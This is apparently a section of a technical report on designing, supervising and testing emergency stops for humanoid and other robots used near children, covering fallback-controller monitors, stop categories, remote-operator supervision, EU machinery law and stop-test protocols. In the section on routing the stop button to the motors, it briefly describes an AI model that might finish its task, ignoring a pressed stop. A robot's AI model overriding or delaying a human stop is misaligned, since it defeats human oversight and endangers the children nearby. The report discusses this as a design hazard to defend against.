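The researchers recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. They loaded moments from the recordings into a simulator and started the fallback controller from each one. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached the upright pose without incident, and unsafe if it fell or hit something. The network learned to predict the label from the robot's state. Most moments are easy to classify, so they looked for those where the network did worst, took more samples around similar moments and trained it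 again.

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 7,212 evenly spaced samples | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation, 7,339 samples concentrated on difficult moments | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, separate test with the most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Recordings of a real G1 | 94.1% | 70.0% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the stops were simulated. The researchers recorded the real robot doing the task five more times, then ran the stops in the simulator to find out which moments were unsafe. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the network predicts the results of simulated stops from real movements. The network missed about one unsafe state in 17 and raised a false alarm in 30% of the safe ones.

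In the evenly spaced samples from the real robot, about 35% of states were unsafe, so pressing the button would have caused a fall or a collision during roughly a third of the task. In the simulation tests, the failure was usually a collision, in which the robot's legs stood still while its arms hit something on the way to the default pose. The fallback controller takes no account of the robot's surroundings, so an arm could just as easily hit a child beside the robot.

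The share of unsafe states that the network recognised also fell, from 88.8% to 74.7%, when the simulated floor had more grip, because a sudden halt could tip the robot over the edge of its feet. A kindergarten's rubber play mat might have the same effect.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the monitor could trigger a stop early, before the robot reaches a state where it can't stop safely, and this is a good use for it. The monitor must never delay or block a person's press of the stop button, because ISO requires that the person pressing it need not think about the consequences. If stopping would be dangerous at some points in a task, the robot should do that task only when no children are around.

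Sun and colleagues go too far in arguing that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2, a level on an industrial scale for the reliability of safety functions. The 99% figure comes from simulation and covers only the network's predictions. It doesn't account for the possibility that a sensor fails, the computer crashes, or the fallback controller can't keep the robot balanced. Three of the paper's seven authors also wrote *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, which takes the more cautious view that such a monitor can reduce the risk but can't by itself support a certificate.

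### The fail-passive gap

Most machines are fail-passive, which means they stop when they lose power and stay stopped even if nothing works. A standing humanoid, however, is safe only while its sensors, computer and motors all work. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a paper by Siemens engineers, calls this difference the fail-passive gap.

To find out where the gap lies, the engineers built a conventional safety system around a G1 that moved a small cube between two workstations. The work area measured 3 metres by 1.5 metres, and a light curtain, a row of invisible beams, guarded its open side. When somebody broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless signal and the robot came to a balanced standstill, the safe state the engineers had chosen.

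Certified industrial parts can detect the person and signal the robot to stop. The engineers left three other parts out of their safety argument. The robot's onboard computer receives that signal but isn't built for safety functions. Nobody has established the balancing software's failure rate. The engineers also couldn't show how reliable the robot's LiDAR is, a laser sensor that makes it stop for obstacles.

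A conventional machine can be stopped by a pair of switches that cut the power, whereas the humanoid relies on its computer and balancing software to stop. Siemens puts the dangerous failure rate of one such pair of switches at 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in almost 700 million hours, but there is no comparable figure for the humanoid.

The engineers measured that the robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill. The electronics add about 0.1 seconds, for a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. If the wireless link fails, the system can take up to 192 milliseconds to detect the failure, which raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A child running at four metres per second covers about five metres in that time.

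The paper also reports tests in which the wireless connection was cut in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. The paper also gives no success rate for stops triggered by the button while the robot was walking or handling the cube.

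A walking robot is harder to stop in mid-step than with both feet on the ground. It first has to put its raised foot down, and it may fall if it brakes too sharply. A child may also be standing where the foot has to land.

The stop also doesn't fit the usual categories. The engineers tentatively compare it to category 1, but the robot keeps its power after halting, as in category 2, which suits a pause better than an emergency. To avoid this, the robot could halt, slowly lower itself into a posture that needs no power, such as sitting on a seat or crouching stably, and then switch off.

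Somebody may have pressed the emergency stop because the balancing software is faulty. A separate circuit should therefore cut the power if the robot hasn't come to rest within a set time, perhaps 1.5 seconds. The robot may then fall, so children still need to stay far enough away that it can't fall on them.

### The chess robot in Moscow

A robot that grips can trap a child if it stops while still holding on. In July 2022, a seven-year-old boy was playing chess against a robot arm at the Moscow Open. The robot had just taken one of his pieces when he reached in to make his next move. The arm caught his finger and held it for several seconds, until a woman and three men freed him. His finger was broken, and he finished the tournament in a cast.

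Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy had hurried instead of giving the robot time to answer. Sergey Smagin of the Russian Chess Federation said the boy had apparently broken the safety rules. But children often move quickly in chess, so a robot that is safe only if a seven-year-old waits his turn is badly designed.

The public accounts don't make clear whether the bone broke in the first grab, under the pressure afterwards or during the struggle to free him. Pressing a stop button would have been too late if the first grab broke it. If the pressure did, a stop that only froze the arm might have left his finger trapped under the same load.

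A weaker gripper would have protected him better than any stop button. A 50-gram chess piece weighs about half a newton. If the coefficient of friction between the piece and the gripper is 0.5, two jaws can hold it by pressing with half a newton each. Even with a tenfold margin, each jaw would press with only five newtons, far below the 140 newtons of sustained force that ISO allows on the back of an adult's hand. The arm also needs a low limit on how hard it can push down, because it could pin a finger to the board without closing its jaws.

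### How to free a trapped hand

Brakes and motors that hold an arm in place also hold it against whatever it is pressing on. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues measured this in 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a device that imitates the back of an adult's hand (*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, 2022). In many of the tests, a pressure-sensitive skin triggered the stop. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the skin.

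On the UR10e robot arm, a skin that triggered the emergency stop reduced the average peak force by 56% compared with the bare arm, but the arm then stayed pressed against the device. When the skin triggered a milder "safeguard stop", the peak force fell by only 10%, but the arm bounced back and ended the contact. A second arm, a KUKA iiwa, stayed pressed against the device with more than the permitted 140 newtons, even with padding. The stop that reduces the impact force most may therefore also keep a hand trapped, so a robot used near children needs a way to release the hand after it stops.

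| Method | How it frees the child | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The gripper opens | The robot drops what it is holding; a hand pinned by the arm itself stays trapped |
| Back-driving by hand | An adult pushes the joints backwards | The gears or brakes are too stiff, or the arm drops when its brakes let go |
| Reversal | The robot retraces its last few centimetres | It needs power and working software, and could hit somebody behind it or close a joint on a finger |

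A gripper should release by default. A spring can open the jaws when the power goes off, so the release works even if the software has crashed. Designers should check what a gripper does without power, because many industrial grippers keep their hold to avoid dropping a part.

Reversing is suitable when a robot arm has pinned a hand to a table, provided the arm moves slowly, travels only a few centimetres and stops if it meets resistance. Reversing is riskier when a finger is caught in a joint, because the robot may not be able to detect which direction opens the gap.

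Back-driving is the last resort and should always be possible. An adult may have to do it with one hand while holding a child with the other, so it shouldn't require two strong people or a tool that has to be fetched. If the arm has a brake release, somebody must support the arm before anyone releases the brake. None of the three methods reliably frees hair wound round a joint, so staff should keep scissors nearby.

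### Stopping with something in its hand

A gripper that always opens in an emergency stop will drop whatever it is carrying. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) describes a kindergarten humanoid that puts a can on a table. If it leaves the can two centimetres from the edge, a child who runs past and bumps the table can knock it off, so the robot has to place it at least ten centimetres from the edge. An emergency stop can interrupt the robot before it finishes, leaving the can on the edge or still in the air.

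A full 350-gram can dropped from 60 centimetres lands with about two joules of energy. It might bruise a toe, but it could do more harm to a toddler's head. A pan of hot soup would be far worse. Near children, a robot's gripper should hold only things that are harmless if they fall, so that it can open after every stop. Heavier things can go in a deep tray fixed to a stable wheeled base, which holds them without power. The robot must carry hot or sharp things only after the children have left.

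### Which stop for which robot

No single standard gives the choices below. They are a starting point, and the designer still has to check them on the actual machine.

| Robot | Emergency stop | Safe state | What to check near children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tabletop robot | Category 0 | Limp and resting on the table | Its arm can't pinch a finger as it drops, and it can't fall off the table |
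| Wheeled robot | Category 0 with automatic brakes, or category 1 if it is tall or fast | Stationary, brakes on | An adult can quickly move it off a child's foot |
| Robot arm | Usually category 1 | Stationary, brakes on, gripper open | It doesn't sag or keep pressing |
| Four-legged robot | Category 1 | Lying on its belly, power off | No hand or foot is under its body or between its legs |
| Humanoid | Category 1, ending on a seat or in a stable crouch | Supported without power, hands open | Children stay out of falling distance until the power is off |

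A tall wheeled robot may tip over if its brakes lock suddenly, so it should slow down before it loses power. A robot that balances on two wheels has the same problem as a humanoid and needs to be stopped in the same way.

A category 0 stop is sometimes better for an arm. Peak force was 67% lower than with a bare arm when the skin on the KUKA iiwa triggered a category 0 stop, and about 35% lower when it triggered a category 1 stop. Both figures come from a setting in which the arm's own collision sensing triggered a category 1 stop. If the brakes hold the arm up and measurements show a similar reduction in force, the designer should choose category 0.

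A four-legged robot is steadier than a humanoid and falls a shorter distance, but its legs still fold when they lose power. If its body weighs 15 kilograms and drops 30 centimetres, it releases about 44 joules, a quarter of the energy calculated for the humanoid. It should lie down slowly and stop if it touches something on the way down.

An overhead frame can hold the weight of a humanoid that has to stand. If the frame catches the robot before it can drop or swing into anyone, a category 0 stop can be used again. The robot looks less impressive on stage with a frame, but the safety of the children in the front row no longer depends on the balancing software.

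### ISO 25785-1 and the argument over stop rules

ISO is writing a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled machines. BSI, the British standards body, says it should fill a gap left by existing rules for industrial robots and driverless trucks. According to ISO, the first part, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft under review in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, says the work began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028.

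Even the finished standard won't cover a kindergarten or a museum show, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a remotely steered show robot could be outside its scope for two reasons. Designers can still use its methods once they are published, but complying with it doesn't make a humanoid safe for children.

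The Information's *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* reports a "rift among some roboticists" over how strict the industrial standards should be. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, technology chief of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, argues that today's rules rely too much on full stops. He wants robots to slow down, change course or pause according to the risk, partly because cutting a humanoid's power can be more dangerous than the original hazard. In a crowded area, for example, the robot would slow down automatically instead of shutting down and waiting for a manual reset.

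Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a trade show that the humanoid industry was "silent with regards to safety" and lacked even a basic red-button stop, according to Tech Briefs (2025). Universal Robots, which makes fixed arms and so has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of humanoids, treats fall prevention as a safety function that needs its own reliability rating. Figure, another humanoid maker, wants certification to depend on where a robot works, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

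Employees of two of these companies, Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics, are among the leaders of the US delegation helping to write the ISO 25785-1 standard. They know the machines well, but they work for companies that sell them.

Bivans is right that cutting power can be the wrong response, and a robot that slows down as children approach will need fewer emergency stops. But his graded responses depend on the robot judging the situation correctly, and people need an emergency stop most when the robot has misjudged it. Near children, the stricter rule is better. A maker who can't show that the stop is safe to press at any moment should seat the robot, support it from above or keep the children out of its reach.

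## Choosing how a human supervises the robot

Even when a robot can be stopped safely at any moment, someone has to decide how much a person controls it during normal operation. A person can steer it directly, approve each action in advance, watch and intervene, or let it work alone and respond to its alerts.

| Arrangement | What the human sees | How fast the human can act | How it fails | What it suits near children |
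|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control | The room itself, or a camera's view of it | One reaction time, plus the delay of the link | A wrong command, a blind spot or a lost connection | Therapy and storytelling with a small, gentle robot |
| Approval of each action | The proposed action and the scene | No hurry beforehand; a full reaction time once the robot moves | The person approves out of habit, or a child moves after the approval | Slow turn-taking, such as handing over a toy |
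| Watching with power to intervene | Everything the robot does, while the person keeps looking | About 1.5 seconds for an attentive adult | Attention drifts | Slow deliveries, or games with a light robot |
| Autonomy with alerts | Nothing until an alert arrives, then usually a camera view | Several seconds to minutes | The robot misses the danger and sends no alert | Cleaning after the children have left |

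A remotely controlled robot with an enabling device stays still if the operator does nothing, as does a robot that needs approval. When a person supervises by watching or responding to alerts, the robot keeps going if nobody acts, so the stronger and faster it is, the less a designer should rely on these methods while children are present.

Direct control lets a person, rather than the AI, choose the robot's movements, but that person can still make mistakes, as the museum's account of the kick in Xiangyang shows. A remote operator also sees less than someone in the room. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a 140-kilogram wheeled robot with two arms, controlled by an operator wearing a virtual reality headset. The headset shows about 160 degrees of the scene, but the operator's view to the sides and behind is still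 limited. The team added a view from above that appears when the robot reverses. This view is accurate only at floor level, so a toddler's feet would appear in the right place but the head might not.

Approving each action gives a person time to think, but it becomes tedious. If a therapy robot makes one gesture every ten seconds, the therapist has to tap 180 times in half an hour, and will probably soon tap without looking. She could approve small, harmless gestures as a group and separately approve anything that brings the robot closer to the child. Each approval should also expire quickly. A child running at four metres per second covers eight metres in two seconds, so the scene may have changed by the time the arm moves.

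Watching the robot requires a person who has no other job at the time. Alerts demand much less attention, but they depend on the robot detecting that something is wrong. They help when it is stuck, unsure or low on battery, but not when it mistakes a child for a cushion.

A robot may also see trouble that it didn't cause. Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, used an exhibit in Karlsruhe, Germany, to ask passers-by what a robot should do in four imagined situations. Many wrote that it should immediately stop a child who was running into traffic. People were more hesitant about two children fighting at school, and suggested that the robot watch, give a spoken warning or fetch an adult. The exhibit collected only 65 notes and couldn't count votes reliably. But calling an adult is also safer than having the robot separate the children, because a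 robot strong enough to do that could hurt them.

One robot can be supervised in several ways in a day, such as by direct control in a therapy session and by alerts when it cleans the empty room at night. A light on the robot should show which one is in use. Otherwise a teacher may think a remote operator is steering when nobody is.

### From the button to the motors

In all four arrangements, the emergency stop has to bypass the AI model, because learned systems cannot be relied on to stop when told to. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues that safety must not depend on the AI being right. He calls for a physical emergency brake and for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

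The table follows one press through a sound design and a poor one. The delays are assumed values.

| Step | Sound design | Poor design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The press forces open two electrical contacts (no delay) | The press sends a message over Wi-Fi (0.1 s) |
| 2 | A safety relay detects that the current has stopped in either circuit (0.02 s) | The message waits while the main computer processes camera images (0.3 s) |
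| 3 | The relay orders the motor drives to brake and starts a timer (0.03 s) | The AI model reads the message among its other inputs and chooses what to do (0.6 s) |
| 4 | The drives brake the robot | The planning software works out a new movement and sends it to the motors (0.2 s) |
| 5 | When the timer runs out, the relay cuts the motors' power, even if the drives didn't obey | The motors keep their power |

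The good design takes 0.05 seconds to start braking, and the poor one takes 1.2 seconds. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the robot travels seven centimetres before braking starts with the good design and almost 1.7 metres with the poor one. The poor design also has worse faults than this delay. If the main computer has crashed, the stop message gets no further than step 2. If the model finishes its task before stopping, the robot carries on even though the computer is working and someone has pressed the button.

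A sound design notifies the AI computer when somebody presses the stop, so that the AI doesn't keep planning, but the stop should never wait for the AI's reply. The AI may also trigger extra stops, for example when a camera system recognises a crawling baby. A humanoid needs its balancing software during step 4, which is why the separate timer in step 5 is so important.

Lenz and colleagues gave their robot two stops. The wireless stop makes the arms hold their position and cuts power to the wheels, so a person can push the robot away. The stop on the robot disconnects the battery, which shuts down everything, including the computer. Both are useful near children, because an adult can use the first to roll a heavy robot off a child's foot and the second if the software has failed.

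The robot's automatic restart also shouldn't be used near children. If an arm stops itself, for example after hitting something at high speed, software restarts it unless somebody has pressed the manual stop. This makes sense in a competition, where the team can't intervene without ending the attempt. In a classroom, the arm may have hit a child's head, so an adult has to check what happened before it moves again.

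### When the connection drops

A robot under remote control needs a way to detect that it has lost contact with its operator. Usually, the operator's station sends a short "still connected" signal perhaps 20 times a second. Each signal restarts a timer in the robot's safety electronics. If the timer reaches its limit, the robot halts and goes to its safe state.

A long limit lets the robot travel further with nobody in control, while a short one causes needless halts. To find the longest acceptable limit, the designer first chooses D, the distance that the robot may cover after the last signal. With v for speed, a for deceleration and t4 for the delay before braking, as in the earlier formula, the limit is:

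L = D/v − v/2a − t4

1X's home humanoid NEO walks at about 1.4 metres per second, according to the maker's figures in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026). If a robot at this speed must stop within one metre, slows at 2 metres per second squared and takes 0.1 seconds to start braking, the stop command must reach it within 1/1.4 − 1.4/4 − 0.1, or about 0.26 seconds.

| Speed | Braking distance | Longest time limit | Distance covered with a limit of one second |
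|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 0.49 m | 0.26 s | 2.0 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.65 s | 1.35 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 1.8 s | 0.6 m |

With 20 signals a second, a limit of 0.26 seconds halts the robot after five missing signals in a row. If the network loses 1% of signals at random, this will practically never happen. If it loses 10%, the robot will halt about once every 90 minutes. Real networks lose signals in bursts, so the designer should record the gaps in the actual building, on a day when every class is online. If the limit causes too many halts, the designer should slow the robot or improve its radio link rather than raise the limit, because a higher limit would let the robot travel farther before halting and reduce the distance that protects the child. Lenz and colleagues sent their arm commands over two Wi-Fi bands at once, so that interference on one didn't interrupt them.

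The signal should also show that a person is in control. An app can keep sending it in the background after the operator's screen has frozen or the operator has walked away. Linking the signal to an enabling device in the operator's hand solves the problem of an absent operator. To deal with a frozen screen, the station should stop sending the signal when fresh camera images stop arriving. When the connection returns, the robot should stay still until someone has checked the scene and given a new command, since the old one may send it towards a child who has moved.

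### What EU law requires of a supervisor

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains the EU's rules on supervising autonomous mobile machines and applies from 20 January 2027. It defines them as mobile machines with a mode in which they ensure all their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Their supervisor receives information or alerts at a distance, doesn't watch all the time and can give only limited orders. In this report's terms, this is autonomy with alerts.

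Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets out what the supervisor can do:

- The supervisor may remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and may do nothing else.
- These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.
- The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and raise an alert when a danger needs intervention.
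- If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

Read literally, the second rule blocks the remote stop when a camera fails, which is when a supervisor might want it most. Under the fourth rule, a designer can avoid this problem by treating the loss of the view as the loss of the supervisory function and making the robot halt by itself. Near children, a remote stop should work whether or not the supervisor has a picture.

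Under section 3.3, the machine's own control system must perform the safety functions even when a supervisor gives the orders, so a remote "start" can't override a sensor that has detected a child. Each remote control must also clearly identify the machine it operates. Section 3.3.3 requires an autonomous machine to work inside a protected enclosure, to detect people and obstacles, or to do both if the risk assessment requires it. A remotely controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The regulation doesn't set that time, so the manufacturer has to determine it.

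The same section exempts a machine's travel from the regulation's general rules on stopping, including those on emergency stops. Travel has its own braking rules instead. A robot that only drives around should still have an emergency stop if it is used near children, even though a manufacturer might read the exemption to mean that it doesn't need one.

The supervision rule also begins with "where relevant". Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the regulation doesn't specify when human supervision is necessary or how to staff it. The European Commission's guidance could help, but its notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

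The EU's AI Act contains a broader duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, but in May 2026 the EU removed machinery from the rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*). Until it does, section 3.2.4 is the closest thing to a specific EU rule on supervising a robot in a school corridor.

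### Which home and school robots the law covers

Mahler concludes that robots count as machinery unless an exclusion applies. The most important exclusion for robots in the home covers household appliances intended for domestic use that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws. In the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council cite a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example.

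It isn't clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance too. Some home robots, such as robot lawnmowers, count as machinery. EGMF's *Robotic Mowers*, a guide from the garden machinery industry, lists the older machinery directive among the laws that apply to them. A humanoid called Mornine has also received a machinery safety certificate from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, its maker told Robotics and Automation News (2025). This shows that a humanoid can count as machinery, but not whether one sold purely for housework does.

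| Robot | Does the regulation cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School delivery robot | Yes | It's mobile machinery and not for domestic use |
| Robot arm fixed to a classroom table | Yes, but not the supervision rules above | It doesn't travel |
| Research robot on trial in a school | Probably | The research exclusion is for machines designed for temporary use in laboratories |
| Humanoid in a museum show | Probably | The exclusion for artistic performances covers machines that move performers |
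| Robot vacuum cleaner for homes | Probably not | It's a household appliance |
| Humanoid for housework | Unclear | It may count as a household appliance |
| Toy robot | Mostly not | More specific toy safety law takes over |

The exclusion for performances mentions only machinery "intended to move performers", which describes a stage lift better than a dancing robot. Mahler reads it more broadly, as covering robots used in artistic performances. Exhibitors may also show a robot that doesn't meet the rules at a trade fair, exhibition or demonstration if a visible sign says so. They must still take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations, but parents can't assume that a robot on show meets the rules.

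A home robot outside the regulation still has to be safe under the EU's general product safety law, which covers consumer robots according to Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026). That general duty is much less specific than a rule that the robot can't run without an active supervisory function. A family buying a humanoid therefore has good reason to ask the maker whether it meets section 3.2.4, even if the regulation doesn't apply.

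### One supervisor for ten robots

Companies will want one person to supervise many robots, because paying one supervisor per robot is expensive. Suppose each of ten robots needs attention 2% of the time, independently of the others. When one needs help, there is about a 17% chance (1 − 0.98^9) that the supervisor is already busy with at least one of the other nine.

| Robots per supervisor | Chance that the supervisor is busy, if each robot needs attention 2% of the time | The same, at 5% |
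|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 8% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 37% |
| 20 | 32% | 62% |

Ten robots together make 24 requests an hour. If each request takes the supervisor 30 seconds to handle, about four of them will arrive while the supervisor is busy. Those four wait around 15 seconds on average, and a robot rolling at half a metre per second would cover 7.5 metres in that time.

The true figures are probably worse. If a supervisor who switches to a new classroom needs ten seconds to work out what is happening there, each request lasts 40 seconds instead of 30, and the 17% rises to about 22%. The robots' problems are also correlated. At break time children fill every corridor at once, and a network fault or a bad software update can affect all ten robots together, leaving nine waiting.

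Giving the supervisor fewer robots creates a different problem, because people are bad at watching for rare events. If a single robot needs attention 2% of the time, the supervisor has nothing to do for the other 98%. The European Parliament and Council tell designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is sensible but hard to follow when a robot needs constant watching.

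The best solution is for a robot to halt before it requests help and stay halted until the supervisor answers. A queue of requests then causes a delay instead of endangering a child. Halting this way doesn't protect against dangers the robot fails to detect, so a robot that could hurt a child still needs someone in the room with an emergency stop, however many remote supervisors the company employs.

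### Remote operators in therapy, teaching and homes

*Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (Mott, 2024) reports that robots that help children in therapy, teaching and remote healthcare look autonomous to a child, but people operate them. On one platform, Peerbots, the operator presses buttons to make the robot say prepared lines and can adjust its pitch, gaze and, on some robots, movement. Mott interviewed early users and ran group tests with beginners. Therapists valued being able to adapt when a session took an unexpected turn, and Mott recommends giving such robots little autonomy.

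Mott also found that operating a robot takes attention and that beginners found it confusing and slow to learn. A therapist choosing the robot's next sentence isn't looking at its arm. This matters little if the robot only talks and turns its head, but if it can pinch or push, a second adult should hold the emergency stop. Mott suggests doing some of the work outside the session, such as preparing the robot's lines beforehand, which would also give the therapist more time to look at the child.

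In homes, the best-known example is 1X's NEO, which is 1.68 metres tall and weighs about 30 kilograms. In July 2026, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would control it at first. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praised NEO's hands but wrote that it still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. According to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, NEO was on sale by late October but still worked under an operator in a virtual reality headset.

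For a family, this means a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras while a child runs around in pyjamas. The operator may see the child's face, bedroom and daily routine, and hear family arguments. A child who thinks she is talking to a robot may say things she would never tell an unknown adult. Friends who come to play are also on camera, and their parents may not know.

Privacy and safety conflict when a person operates the robot remotely. The operator can't avoid a child they can't see, so the robot must stop when its camera is covered. Blurring faces hides the child's identity while keeping her outline and distance visible, but it also hides a frightened expression. A remote operator also can't free a trapped hand, so they don't replace an adult in the room.

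The simplest rule for homes is that a remote operator may connect only when the children are out, or when a parent has agreed to that session and stays beside the robot. The robot should make the operator's presence obvious. Lenz and colleagues' robot shows an animated image of the operator's face on a screen, which is a much clearer sign to a child than a small light. The company should record nothing by default, vet its operators as a school vets its staff, and keep a log that parents can read, showing who connected and when.

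## Testing the robot and its stop before children are present

Even with a well-designed stop and an attentive supervisor, testers still need to show that this particular robot stops in the room where it will be used. They should do this in six steps, so that most faults appear while nobody is close enough to be hurt.

### Six steps from the bench to the classroom

| Step | What happens | What the results must show before the next step | What sends the robot back |
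|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bench test | The robot runs while bolted down or hanging from a frame | Every stop device works, and a pulled wire also stops the robot | A missed stop: repair it and start again |
| 2. Empty room | The robot does everything it will do with children, in the real room, with staff behind a barrier | It passes the full stop test, stays in its area and never falls | A missed stop or a fall: back to the bench |
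| 3. Child-sized dummies | Dummies stand, sit, lie and roll into its path | It halts before reaching them, or touches them far more gently than the adult limits allow and doesn't knock them over | A harder contact than the designer calculated: back to the empty room |
| 4. Adults acting as children | They crawl, run out from behind furniture, grab the arm and ignore instructions | No unplanned contact, and the watcher stops the robot in time | Any unplanned contact: back to the dummies |
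| 5. A few children, one adult each | Short sessions, starting with the gentlest activity | No near misses, and the adults notice when a child wants to leave | A near miss: back to the adults |
| 6. Normal use | The full group takes part | One clean press of each stop device every day | A missed or slow stop, a near miss or an injury: out of use, then back |

The last column shows the minimum the team should go back after a fault. The team should return to the earliest step that could have revealed the fault, then repeat every later step. If the gripper catches a girl's sleeve in step 5, the robot goes back to step 3, where a dummy in a loose jumper could have revealed the problem. No child should be in the room during the first four steps, even for a rehearsal like the one the museum in Xiangyang described.

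Before testing starts, the team should write down what the robot is supposed to do. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists what the description of each safety function needs to include, such as the event that triggers the function and the reaction that brings the machine to its safe state. Without such a description, testers who see a robot sag slowly to the floor could easily decide afterwards that it was meant to do so.

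### Dummies and adults on their knees

*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) used a child dummy one metre tall and weighing 15 kilograms, like a child of three to five. At one metre per second, the robot's blow to the dummy's head scored 10 on a head injury scale on which the car industry accepts up to 500. The fall afterwards was much worse. In seven of 14 trials with the child dummy, hitting the concrete floor carried a risk of serious head injury above 50%, and the robot's speed made little difference. The speed limit of 1.5 metres per second from these tests therefore accounts for the blow but not the fall. Testers need to record whether the dummy falls, even when the robot barely touches it.

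A school can make a crude dummy from children's clothes and 15 kilograms of sand. Tests with the dummy will show whether the robot detects a small body on the floor and whether it pushes the body over, but measuring the forces requires a laboratory with proper instruments. A dummy also can't step back or grab a table to keep its balance, as a child might. Camera software may treat a dummy differently from a child, so testers should vary its clothes and posture and partly cover it with a blanket.

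In step 4, adults deliberately do things to the robot that a child might do. Kindergarten teachers are good at this because they know what children try, such as hugging the robot's leg or feeding it a crayon. The adults should wear eye protection and test the gaps in the robot's joints with a rod as thin as a child's finger instead of their own hands.

Step 5 can't show that the robot is safe. Even after twenty sessions without an incident, the true rate could still be about one incident in every seven sessions. The sessions with children are meant to reveal unexpected problems, and the robot should already be harmless enough that such problems do no damage.

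### The stop test

Testers run this protocol in step 2, with a humanoid in a slack harness that catches it only once it is clearly falling.

| Condition | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every device | Presses each button, and pulls a cord at both ends and in the middle | The robot stops every time |
| Every posture and speed | Presses at full speed, in mid-step, while turning, with the arm stretched out and with the heaviest load | It reaches its safe state without falling or hitting anything |
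| Low battery | Repeats the worst cases just above the charge at which the robot refuses to run, and with a weak battery in the wireless button | It stops as quickly as before, or has already stopped itself |
| Lost connection | Switches off the radio link while the robot moves, then carries the wireless button out of range | It stops by itself within its time limit |
| Frozen software | Halts the main computer's program, then presses | It still stops |
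| Two devices at once | Presses two together, then resets only one | It stays stopped until the tester resets both |
| Reset without restart | Sends a start command during the stop, then resets and waits a minute | It doesn't move until somebody gives a new start command |

A lost connection needs particular care with humanoids. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that one version of its humanoid, Digit, had its safety controller outside the robot and would fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, but it still kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

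The tester should check what happens when the stop is reset after interrupting a gesture. *SPRITE* (Short, Short and colleagues, 2020) describes a 30-centimetre tabletop robot whose stop button cuts power to the motors while its software keeps running. The design is sensible, but on any robot built this way, the software may have continued past the point where the motors stopped, and the motors could jump to catch up when somebody resets the stop. The tester should press the stop in the middle of a wave, wait until the wave would have ended, and only then reset it.

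Four devices, five postures and three speeds make 60 combinations. With five presses for each, the test takes 300 presses, or about five hours at one a minute, not counting the special conditions.

A phone that films 240 frames a second times each stop to within about four milliseconds. The clock starts when the hand moves the button and ends when the last part of the robot stops, including any sway. The distance is the furthest that any part travels in that time, which is often a hand and not the base. For every press, the team notes:

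- the device, posture, speed, load and floor
- the battery charge and the software version
- the time, the distance and the position in which the robot came to rest
- anything odd, including a missed stop that somebody thinks they can explain.

The slowest time and the longest distance matter most. The total stopping time is the robot's slowest time plus the time the watcher takes to respond, which is measured in drills.

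### What 299 clean presses prove

If each press of the emergency stop has an independent probability p of failing, the chance of n presses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance of 299 presses without a failure would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 299 presses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

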